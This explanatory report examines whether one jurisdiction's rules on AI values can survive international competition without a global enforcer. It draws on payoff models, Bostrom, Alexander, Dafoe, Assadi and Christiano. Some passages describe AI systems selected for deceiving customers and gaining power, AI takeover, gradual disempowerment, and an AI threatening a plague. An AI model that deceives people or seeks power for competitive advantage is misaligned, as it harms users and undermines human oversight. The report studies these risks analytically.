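# Whether one jurisdiction's rules on AI values can survive competition without global enforcement

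## What rules on AI values are, and how competition can undo them

Governments decide who may buy the most advanced AI chips and require developers to publish information about their models. Since about 2023, they have also begun to legislate how the models themselves behave. A *values rule* is a legal requirement on what an AI system may pursue, favour, refuse or say. China, the United States and several US states already have one. Each is a *jurisdiction*, a body that makes and enforces law over a territory, and each competes with others for business, influence and sometimes military strength. If a values rule makes AI systems less profitable or less useful, it puts the jurisdiction that keeps it at a disadvantage to rivals without it. Scholars and officials disagree about whether a values rule can survive this competition without an authority that can impose it on everyone.

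### Three examples, and what a values rule is not

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to adhere to "core socialist values" (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), White House budget director Vought told US federal agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only under contracts that demand truthful answers to factual questions and neutrality between ideologies. A New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 bars chatbots from a dozen kinds of conduct with users under 18, including flattery and encouraging secrecy (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

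Most of the list in New York's bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), concerns what a chatbot says. One item comes closer to addressing what a system pursues, because it bars operators from giving minors a chatbot whose outputs put user engagement ahead of its safety guardrails.

Rules on speed, chips and disclosure differ from rules on AI values, though legislators often pass them together. A limit on how fast companies may develop stronger models, or on who may import chips, applies regardless of what the finished system values. A disclosure rule requires a company to tell people something but doesn't otherwise constrain the system. One section of the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* contains both a disclosure rule and a values rule. Operators must notify minors that the chatbot is not human, and they must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques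 that prolong an emotional relationship. By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws with similar mixtures, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The difference matters for competition because a speed rule delays a company, whereas a values rule deprives it of whatever the forbidden conduct would have earned.

### How a rule can fail

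A rule on AI values survives if it stays in law, officials enforce it, and it still governs a substantial share of the AI in use.

Repeal is the most visible way for a rule to fail. When President Trump took office in 2025, he rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI and called its safeguards onerous. Letting a rule lapse has the same effect but draws less attention. Vought's December 2025 memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

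A rule can also weaken while its text stays the same. Wikipedia's *Race to the bottom* cites a study by Davies and Vadlamannati, who found that developing countries compete over how strictly they enforce their labour laws rather than over the laws themselves. Rules on AI values leave plenty of room for lax enforcement. Vought's memorandum requires agencies to collect at least four things from a vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary card describing the model, guides for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency could file all four without ever testing the model's answers. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued guidance applying the memorandum to its own purchasing, which shows that the rule has reached procurement offices but not yet that it is being enforced. New York's law is vulnerable because it is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told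 Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and an attorney general could narrow them by regulation or by choosing which cases to bring.

The third failure is displacement, in which the rule holds at home but governs a shrinking share of the AI in use. Cruise companies based in rich countries register their ships in countries with minimal labour law, so the rich countries can keep their own labour law while the ships operate under another country's. A values rule is displaced in a similar way if users move to foreign systems or to *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

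How much displacement counts as failure depends on the rule's purpose. New York's law applies only to users who are physically in the state. It might one day govern nearly every conversation between a chatbot and a New York teenager, but only a tiny share of chatbot conversations worldwide. That would be a success if the aim is to protect those teenagers, but nearly irrelevant if the aim is to shape what the most powerful AI systems pursue.

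### Four channels of pressure

*Competitive pressure* is the loss of money, market share, influence or military strength that a jurisdiction expects if it keeps a rule its rivals lack. A *race to the bottom* occurs when jurisdictions respond to this pressure by weakening their rules one after another. The pressure reaches lawmakers by four routes, some of which are more effective against values rules than others.

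The oldest way competition can undo a rule is by drawing firms and capital elsewhere. A rule raises the cost of operating in a place, and if moving is cheaper than staying, a company leaves and takes jobs, tax revenue and investment with it. Often the threat to leave is enough. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if its regulations proved too heavy. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whose objections Wikipedia summarises, thinks this account is a myth because it assumes that governments heed capital and not voters, that rules cost enough to make moving worthwhile, and that no market is large enough to bargain. A rule on AI values can also be written to make moving less useful as a way to avoid it. New York's attorney general may sue an operator "within or outside the state", so a company that moved its offices to Texas would still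 be covered unless it gave up its New York users.

Users can leave even when firms stay. Suppose a rule makes a country's AI systems slightly more expensive, or slightly worse at something people want. Customers abroad switch to a rival's system first, since nothing binds them to the original one, and some customers at home follow. The home developers then earn less, have less to spend on the next model, and fall further behind. The closer the competitors are, the smaller the handicap needed to start this decline. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in the thirteen months to early 2025. When systems are that close, a modest handicap might change which one a customer chooses. Abiri draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a country gains very little by sacrificing its safeguards for speed if leads vanish within months.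 Both inferences seem sound, because the first concerns market share and the second concerns lasting advantage.

A country that loses customers because of its rule on AI values can repeal the rule and try to win them back, but a country that loses a war, or the ability to deter one, may not get a second chance. It may also be unable to see which AI systems a rival's armed forces are running, and so has to plan on guesses. Vought's memorandum, which sets the federal values rule, does not bind national security systems, where pressure from military competition is strongest, although it encourages agencies to apply its principles there where practicable. Vought's stated reason for the exemption is that other policies already govern those systems.

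The last channel is lobbying that invokes a rival. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a nation must give up oversight of AI to win a race. In a submission to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state-level AI rules could harm American competitiveness and national security. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". Abiri argues that the promised gains are mostly illusory, partly because well-designed rules often help innovation. That part of the argument relies on research about environmental regulation, which may or may not carry over to AI. Whether or not Abiri is right, a legislature that wrongly expects a rule to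 cause a competitive loss will repeal it as readily as one that faces a real loss.

Competitive pressure also affects some rules more than others. In 2023, Beijing softened its draft measures on generative AI, which Reuters took as a sign of support for the industry. The revised measures dropped blanket licensing but kept the strict rules on content.

### What the payoffs decide

An example shows why a government might drop a rule it likes. Countries A and B can each keep a values rule or drop it. If both drop it, each gets 1. Each country that keeps the rule adds 1 to its own payoff and, because AI systems cross borders, 1 to the other's. If only one country keeps the rule, it also loses business worth 2 to the other. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

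| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops the rule** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping the rule whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. This is a *collective action problem*, in which each party makes the best choice for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

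Now suppose the rule is worth 3 at home instead of 1, perhaps because voters care a great deal about it, and nothing else changes.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **A drops the rule** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A does better by keeping the rule in either column, 5 against 4 and 2 against 1, so no treaty or inspector is needed. If *h* is the benefit at home and *t* is the business a country loses by keeping the rule alone, the advantage of keeping the rule over dropping it is *h* − *t* in both columns. The benefit to the neighbour cancels out, so a country looking only to its own interest tends to undervalue rules that mostly help others.

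In the top right cell of this second table, A gets 2 and B gets 4. A has fallen behind B but has still chosen well, because dropping the rule would have left it with 1. This holds as long as A cares about its own payoff. If A cares only about its position relative to B, as a military planner might, what matters is A's payoff minus B's. If B drops the rule, A then scores −2 by keeping it and 0 by dropping it. If B keeps the rule, A scores 0 by keeping it and +2 by dropping it. A now does better by dropping the rule whatever B does, so the trap returns even though the payoffs in the table haven't changed.

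In an intermediate case, each side prefers to keep the rule if the other does and to drop it if the other does not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive all three patterns from one model. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm outpaces safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk, restraint remains stable but racing does not. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to competition between the United States and China. It applies only partly to rules on AI values, because the firms in the model hold back to avoid a danger they share. Letting chatbots flatter children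 creates no such shared danger, so a country will keep a rule against it only if the benefits at home are large enough.

The best choice can also change when a game lasts more than one round. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for a safe choice, and has a higher payoff in every round whatever the rival does, as in the first table. But each unsafe choice also raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end, so a player who looked at only one round would misjudge the game. We can therefore conclude very little from calling a competition a race until we know the payoffs.

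### Two sources of the disadvantage

The amount that a lone keeper loses, *t* in the tables, can come from two different sources. One is *pointing cost*, the cost of making an AI system pursue intended values at all, whatever those values are. A developer that wants a politically neutral model has to train it for neutrality, test it on many questions, and correct it when it drifts. Rivals pay some of this cost too, since a company that wants its model to serve only the company's interests must also get the model to do so reliably. The keeper of a values rule pays extra only where the required values are harder to specify or measure than the alternatives, as honesty is harder to measure than clicks.

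*Content cost* is what a system loses because its values forbid some advantageous actions, even when its makers have given it those values perfectly. If two AI agents negotiate for rival companies and one never bluffs, that agent will lose some deals that the other wins, however well its makers trained it. A chatbot that never claims to feel affection may lose a lonely teenager to one that does. Content cost is not always positive, since plenty of customers would pay more for an adviser that does not flatter them, but where it exists, better engineering will not remove it.

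Better training methods could nearly eliminate pointing cost without changing content cost. Content cost is the main concern behind the long-run worry about *value erosion*, the gradual loss of what people care about because actors who give it up outcompete those who keep it.

### Degrees of enforcement

A *worldwide enforcer* is a world government or treaty body that can impose a rule on every jurisdiction. None exists for AI. Without one, a leading power or coalition could bar rule-breakers from its markets or cut off their supply of chips, which would put heavy pressure on outsiders but not impose the rule on them. A treaty might provide for inspections and let each member decide how to respond to violations.

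Within its own jurisdiction, a state can compel compliance directly. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Federal agencies rely on contracts, which they can terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Voluntary pledges are the weakest of these tools. On September 29, 2026, six US companies signed a White House accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

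There are three main views on whether one jurisdiction's rules on AI values can survive competition. Some people think only a worldwide enforcer can sustain such rules, because any jurisdiction outside its reach will profit by dropping them and the rest will have to follow. Others think rules can last without an enforcer wherever the benefit at home or the fear of a shared disaster outweighs what a rival can gain. A third group thinks a leading power or a coalition can sustain the rules if it controls something the others cannot do without.

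## The case that only a worldwide enforcer can keep such rules

People who think that only a worldwide enforcer can sustain values rules accept that a country will keep its rule if its voters care enough, even if a rival gains by dropping its own. But they expect the rule to end up governing hardly anything. The rival earns more each year and can spend the difference on research, weapons and better AI systems. Eventually its systems do most of the world's work, or it is strong enough to dictate terms to the country that kept the rule.

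A rule on AI values can fail under competition even if nobody acts with malice or makes a foolish decision. This requires three conditions: the rule forbids something advantageous, at least one capable actor is outside its reach, and advantages accumulate. If all three hold, a rule that binds ninety-nine countries out of a hundred lets the hundredth win. A treaty among most of the major powers would delay that failure but not prevent it, and only an authority that reaches everyone could keep the rule.

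### From natural selection to a single authority

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described the danger in evolutionary terms in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He saw no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressure always pushes in desirable directions. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he described what could prevent the danger. A *singleton* is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can suppress any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation. It could change which behavior succeeds under evolutionary pressure. A law does the same on a small scale when it fines fraud so heavily that fraudulent firms stop prospering, but only where the law applies.

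Bostrom's claim is broader and more guarded than a demand for world government. A world government is one kind of singleton. A sufficiently powerful and friendly superintelligent machine would be another, as would a world in which all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values. A singleton could even arise from a moral code whose followers favour one another so reliably that outsiders benefit from joining. Bostrom wrote only that some coordination problems "may be unsolvable" among many independent powers, and warned that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

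The blogger Scott Alexander generalized the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He imagines rats on an island where food has run short. One sect gives up making art and spends the time foraging. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and in the end no rat makes art. Alexander finds the same structure in arms races, sweatshops, cancer and jurisdictions that compete for business by cutting taxes. Whenever one competitor can gain an advantage by sacrificing a shared value, the others must do the same or lose out. They all end up about as competitive as before, but without the value. Four things have slowed this process so far: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need of firms and politicians to please customers and voters. Alexander expected technology to weaken most of them faster than coordination could improve.

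Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" applies most directly to a single jurisdiction in its discussion of walled gardens, communities that try to shut out outside competition. A community that bans dangerous research and keeps its markets subordinate to human interests still has neighbours that do neither. It can lose to them, copy them, or spend more and more of its resources on keeping them out. Alexander concluded that this competition ends only if something powerful enough governs all the competitors at once, and he hoped that a superintelligence sharing human values would do so.

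Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, one of several replies, argues that this view is too pessimistic because the view seems to assume that people are completely selfish. According to the reply, niceness can triumph if people are only 95 percent selfish. A little goodwill may well rescue a group caught in a shared trap, since a few members will go first or take the trouble to punish cheats. Goodwill helps less against displacement, because the rats that kept making art didn't vanish through any selfishness of their own.

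In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe took up the old question of whether technology shapes society or people shape technology, and proposed that military and economic competition limits what people can choose. People visibly shape the tools they use at a small scale, but the constraint shows mainly at a larger one. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described how, when one group gains an advantage, the others must adopt its methods or lose their resources to it.

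The military half of this argument has some support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed adoption. But this leaves open how many of its values a country gives up when it adopts a technology, since it can build railways, for example, and keep its religion.

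Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, extended the argument from technology to values. Developers who race to build advanced AI have a reason to cut corners on safety, because safety reduces performance. Dafoe noted that when competition is intense, decision-makers have the same reason to sacrifice any other human value that reduces performance. Dafoe called this value erosion and suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. Dafoe (2022) listed value erosion as one of four clusters of risk, alongside great-power war.

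Dafoe also explained why this kind of harm is hard to regulate. The combustion engine brought urban sprawl, new forms of offensive warfare and climate change, but it is hard to blame any one person for them. Regulators usually look for someone who could have prevented the harm by being more careful. Under strong competition, a more careful company or country might only have lost its place to another.

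UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model in which a high degree of competition can make the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) riskier. The model comes from a paper that Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago helped to write, which also examines which policies governments could use to change the firms' incentives. Countries have no government above them to change their incentives in this way, and a worldwide enforcer would fill that role.

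### Farming, and a future nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could stop the tendency these writers describe and how confident anyone should be that something will. The paper defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Such a future could be good or bad, but it must differ persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have made of the world had they been able to decide. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as a choice, as does competition that somebody set up on purpose, like an election or a regulated market.

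Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by agriculture. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

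A band of foragers that resolved never to farm could keep its resolution and still disappear, and a jurisdiction whose rule on AI values puts it at a competitive disadvantage is in much the same position. But Assadi presents this account of the transition to farming only as a plausible reading of the genetic evidence. The case shows that competition can override what people want when they cannot coordinate, and the foragers had no way to reach agreements across a continent. States have diplomats, satellites and trade sanctions, so they may not be equally helpless.

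Competition can make its results permanent in two ways. If technology eventually stops changing, the practices that are advantageous at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what the competitors want, so that they would not reverse its results even if they later had the chance. For example, a legislature might repeal its rule on AI values, intending to restore it when the race is over, and then find that after decades of living with unrestricted systems, its voters no longer want the rule.

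### Three exits

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a strong defensive advantage, meaning that holding what one has is much easier than taking what others have.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that bring an advantage but do harm in the long run. It might form because national elites gradually hand power to global bodies, or because one state conquers the rest, perhaps after a burst of growth that its rivals don't share. The largest political units have grown from bands to superpowers, which suggests that they could keep growing until one covers the world. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and today's global bodies mostly rely on weak rewards and penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian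 nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons.

Coordination can work without a ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who risked overfishing their waters in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the fishing ground into numbered spots, far enough apart not to interfere with one another. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and then moved along by one every day, so that over a year everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. Assadi uses the case against the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who had assumed that only the state could prevent the ruin of a shared resource. He also gives an international example, the successful campaign to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

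Alanya is an encouraging case, but its rules were easy to enforce. Fishers could see a boat in the wrong place, and the person whose turn it was had good reason to complain. But a data centre where a government trains AI systems without the agreed values can look like any other.

Even rational parties can fail to agree, for reasons Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon. They may have different information about their own strength, which they sometimes cannot reveal without weakening themselves. They may also be unable to guarantee that they will keep an agreement later. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources accordingly. The favoured country is now stronger, and nothing stops it from making new demands. One proposed remedy is for treaty parties to deposit large sums in advance as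 security for their compliance. Another is for rivals to jointly build machines that would enforce the agreement automatically. Assadi is wary of that idea because of a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write a nuclear disarmament inspection program that looked sound but could give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon.

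A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because a community could ignore its competitors without losing anything it cared about. The Andaman Islanders may be a precedent. Farmers could not reach them until navigation improved, and some islanders still live as hunter-gatherers. Assadi mentions that outer space may favour defenders in the very distant future, when the expansion of the universe has separated groups of galaxies. A related hope, close to the idea called strategy-stealing, is that groups with good values can compete as hard as anyone until they are safe and then pursue those values.

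Assadi's model does not show that only a worldwide enforcer can keep such rules, because it also allows for coordination and defensive advantage, neither of which is a form of world government. Someone who believes an enforcer is necessary has to argue that attackers, or better products, will keep reaching every community despite its defences, and that an agreement on AI will fail unless somebody can compel the unwilling. But an agreement with the power to compel everyone is already a worldwide enforcer, so the dispute is partly about definitions. Assadi concedes that the boundary between coordination and government is blurred, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789.

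### Putting numbers on it

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three exits, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not argue for particular values. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

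| Chance that each exit fails, given that the earlier ones failed | Gloomy guess | Hopeful guess |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Strong coordination | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Strong defensive advantage | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Lower bound (product)** | **0.336** | **0.06** |

The pessimist's guesses put the probability of an evolutionary future at 34 percent or more. The optimist gives world government an even chance and thinks each of the other ways out is more likely than not, but still arrives at a probability of at least 6 percent. To lower that bound to 1 percent without changing the first two guesses, the optimist would need to be 95 percent sure of a strong defensive advantage in a world where government and coordination had both failed, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01. Assadi wants the formula to show that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a good deal of confidence in at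 least one of the ways out.

If mutual distrust prevents a world government, it will probably undermine coordination too, so the second number in the formula should be higher than it would be if the two were unrelated. The formula also ignores the chance that humanity goes extinct, or that uncontrolled AI takes over, before any of this can happen. If we assign those disasters an invented probability of 10 percent, the gloomy bound falls from 34 to about 30 percent.

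The pessimistic bound depends on the premise that competition decides the outcome whenever no exit exists. If it does so only half the time, because selection is often too weak or too slow to overcome what people want, the bound halves to about 17 percent. Assadi acknowledges that the bound assumes this premise, and finds it difficult to see how an evolutionary future could be prevented otherwise. That difficulty is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't prove the premise. A combination of partial measures, such as patchy coordination and a modest defensive advantage, might be enough even if neither would be alone.

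The bound also concerns whether the world's people choose their future, a much larger question than whether one jurisdiction's rule survives. New York's chatbot law could fail next year even if people do choose their future, or outlast everyone now alive even if they do not.

### How AI strengthens the argument

Selection among AI systems could be far quicker than selection among states, which works slowly, mostly through conquest, bankruptcy and imitation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection can act on any population whose members vary and compete, including AI systems. He expected competition between companies and between militaries to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He considered remedies including carefully designing the systems' motivations, limiting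 what the systems may do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

If a hundred companies each trained a sales agent slightly differently, some of the agents might mislead customers a little and close more deals. Their makers would sell more copies, and competitors would imitate the agents that seemed to work. After several rounds, most sales agents would mislead customers, although nobody asked for that. A country that banned the practice would remove such agents from its own market, but the selection would continue abroad. The direction of selection depends on who chooses the agents and what they can observe. Buyers will replace an agent they catch lying to them, so selection favours agents that deceive people who can't tell or who have no say in which agent is used.

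Assadi describes a longer version of the same process, in which digital minds become the world's main inhabitants and decision-makers. They could easily copy and modify themselves, and would evolve to be better at their jobs, perhaps by enjoying work more or fearing failure more. In an extreme case that Assadi credits to Bostrom, they lose conscious experience altogether because it doesn't help them compete.

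AI may also weaken the political support that keeps a rule in place. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century. If AI does most of the work, a state can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Companies that profit from replacing people will use their wealth to influence law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist such pressures to eventually lose their place to those who don't.

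This undermines the most hopeful result from the payoff tables, in which a country kept its rule without a treaty because the benefit at home outweighed the lost business. A government that no longer needs its voters' labour or taxes might give that benefit much less weight, and would then drop the rule. The incentives Kulveit and colleagues describe are still untested, because labour's share of income has long been stable and no modern state has been in this position. Citizens would also keep the vote for some time after they stopped being economically necessary, and they might use it to protect the rule.

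Advanced AI could also help people choose their future. Assadi suggests that AGI systems could preserve a civilisation's values very precisely, because they need not age or die, error correction could protect their records, and people could reset a system whose goals had drifted. If such systems also enforced the law, a society might keep its values for as long as it liked. For a single jurisdiction, though, this solves the less serious problem, because it would lower the pointing cost but not the content cost.

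### Why costly practices persist

Assadi raises the objection that many existing practices look like competitive handicaps. If competition were as thorough as the argument requires, it should have removed them by now. Many countries restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably deprive them of cheap energy and healthy workers. Some political constitutions and many features of world religions have lasted for centuries, though they are not obviously the most advantageous arrangements.

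Assadi replies that modern conditions have weakened selection only for a time. People are far richer than subsistence requires, so they can give up some advantage for something they value. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growth in income per person must eventually stop, and population growth could then use up the surplus. Technology has also been changing too quickly for any set of institutions to win out. A practice that suits one level of technology begins to spread, but then the technology changes and a different practice becomes advantageous. If progress slows, the institutions that compete best will have time to displace the others.

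With this reply, the argument still holds for the distant future but is much weaker for the present. If wealth and rapid change let practices survive despite a competitive disadvantage, they can do the same for a values rule, for as long as both last. The part about population is also less convincing for humans than for software that can copy itself in minutes, because people in many rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves.

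AI complicates Assadi's argument about rapid change. Fast progress in AI keeps changing which institutions are advantageous, and by Assadi's reasoning this should protect a country's unusual laws for longer. But it also speeds up selection among AI systems, whose makers can produce a new generation within months. The outcome depends on how fast selection works compared with how fast conditions change, so a jurisdiction's institutions might survive largely intact while the AI systems they are supposed to govern evolve away from the values in the statute.

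The argument also weakens the case for its own remedy, because the more firmly someone believes that competition rather than deliberate choice shapes history, the less reason they have to expect that anyone can deliberately build a worldwide enforcer. Assadi makes a similar point about all efforts to stop value erosion, and adds that a world government would risk global tyranny.

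## The case that rules can last without an enforcer

A worldwide enforcer is unlikely to appear soon, so it matters whether a jurisdiction can keep a rule on AI values without one. Several writers think it can. Some argue that a country with good values can compete as hard as any other, and others that some of those values are an advantage in competition. A country may also be rich or secure enough to accept the disadvantage of keeping the rule. And sometimes governments around the world adopt much the same rule without being forced to.

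### Copying the rival

Suppose AI systems with no regard for human wishes control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) argued that people might then hope to put about 99 percent of the future to uses they like. The argument assumes that whatever strategy the AI systems use to gain influence, a group of people with equal resources has a comparable strategy that gains about as much. People could divide into 99 such groups, and each could do what the AI systems do. All hundred parties would then be in the same position, so each could expect a hundredth of the future.

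*Strategy-stealing*, a term from the mathematics of games like noughts and crosses, means copying another player's strategy. The copying has to yield flexible influence, such as money and computing power, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

A jurisdiction with a rule on AI values could copy its rivals in the same way. Suppose it requires chatbots to be politically neutral, and a rival without that rule is winning customers. The rival's companies buy chips, cut prices, sign up hospitals and banks, and spend the profits on the next model. The first jurisdiction's companies can do all of this too, and only their chatbots' answers about politics will differ. But suppose the rule forbids manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, as Washington State's does, and the rival is winning customers with those techniques. Copying the rival would then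 break the rule. Strategy-stealing therefore protects rules about AI systems' ultimate purpose much better than rules about how they may behave in pursuing it, and most of the American state laws are rules about behavior.

Under this argument, a jurisdiction could expect only to keep its existing share of the world's AI, so a state with 2 percent would keep about 2 percent. Some strategies also depend on a bloc's size. A small bloc gains much less than a large one by preferring to trade with partners who share its values.

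Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and thought the most important was that people might not learn to build AI systems that pursue human goals. Even if they did learn this, several of the other problems would remain. An AI system that doesn't need living people can threaten to release a plague, but people can't make the same threat in return. Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle ones. A reckless minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a sensible starting point, partly because a large majority can stop a minority instead of copying it.

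Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the essay with Christiano, thought "assumption" was a misleading word for something people would have to work to make true. Dai also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI system which defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano answered that users could give such a system a broad instruction, such as to acquire resources and leave them in control. The difficulty seems more serious for governments than for individual users, because a legislature may want officials to understand what an AI system is doing before it acts, which causes a delay that rival governments may not accept.

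### Growing first and spending later

Assadi traces a related argument to Carl Shulman, who in 2012 imagined two civilisations starting to settle the universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. Although the second devotes no resources to happiness, Shulman argued that the first can expand almost as fast by postponing the happy lives until it has settled the most distant galaxies it can reach.

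In the meantime, its spacecraft need to carry only some extra instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that these might slow a craft by one part in a trillion. By the time the expansionists had travelled 10 billion light-years, their rivals would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the differences that chance would produce.

This works only if the race ends. Over a long enough distance, even a trillionth would put the slower civilisation hopelessly behind. Shulman answered that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how far anyone can go. The patient civilisation also has to stay patient, and Assadi is unsure that people would give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future.

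The argument for postponing values until competition ends is much weaker for a legislature. Economic competition has no end point, and few governments plan beyond the next election or two. More fundamentally, postponing a value means doing without it for now. A country might lose little by letting its AI companies grow untaxed for twenty years and then taxing them heavily to pay for pensions. But if it waited twenty years to ban chatbots that flatter teenagers, the ban would come too late to protect today's teenagers.

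### When decency wins

A country wouldn't need to copy its rivals or wait for the race to end if competition favoured the values it wanted to keep. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a keynote in San Diego in December 2025 that it often does. Millidge was responding to Scott Alexander's picture of a world in which competition eliminates everything except the drive to compete. Millidge's first example was plankton, which compete about as fiercely as anything alive, in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism that puts energy into one ability has less for the rest. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, and Millidge compares it to a coalition forming against whoever is winning.

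Millidge thinks human values have a similar origin. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as honour, justice and liberalism, and the liberal societies outcompeted most of the others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Millidge thinks competition produced human values and spare resources mostly let them drift, whereas Alexander thought spare resources had protected them from competition.

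Millidge gives six conditions under which competition tends to produce cooperative values, and doubts that AI systems will meet all of them. Rival governments today meet most of these conditions fairly well.

| Condition | Rival governments today | Future AI systems, according to Millidge |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | In part: no state could defeat all the others together | Gaps might become very large |
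| Gains from cooperating | Usually, though less in military matters | Systems with one fixed goal each may have little to trade |
| A need to deter cheating | Yes, but secret breaches are hard to punish | Systems might read one another's internal states, leaving little need for values that deter cheats |
| Memory and reputation | Yes | Probably better than people's |
| Good communication | Yes | Much faster than speech |
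| Limited ability to calculate, so that general rules are useful | Yes | Systems might work out afresh each time whether cheating pays |

A rule that would fail in a single round can last if countries remember each other's past choices. In the first payoff table in this report, two countries get 3 each if both keep a rule and 1 each if both drop it, and a country that drops it alone gets 4. Suppose they face this choice every year, and each keeps the rule until it sees the other drop it, then drops it for good. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If it gives each year's payoff *d* times the weight of the year before, cheating brings no net gain as long as 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, or *d* is at least one third. Nearly any government is that patient, so the rule can last without an enforcer.

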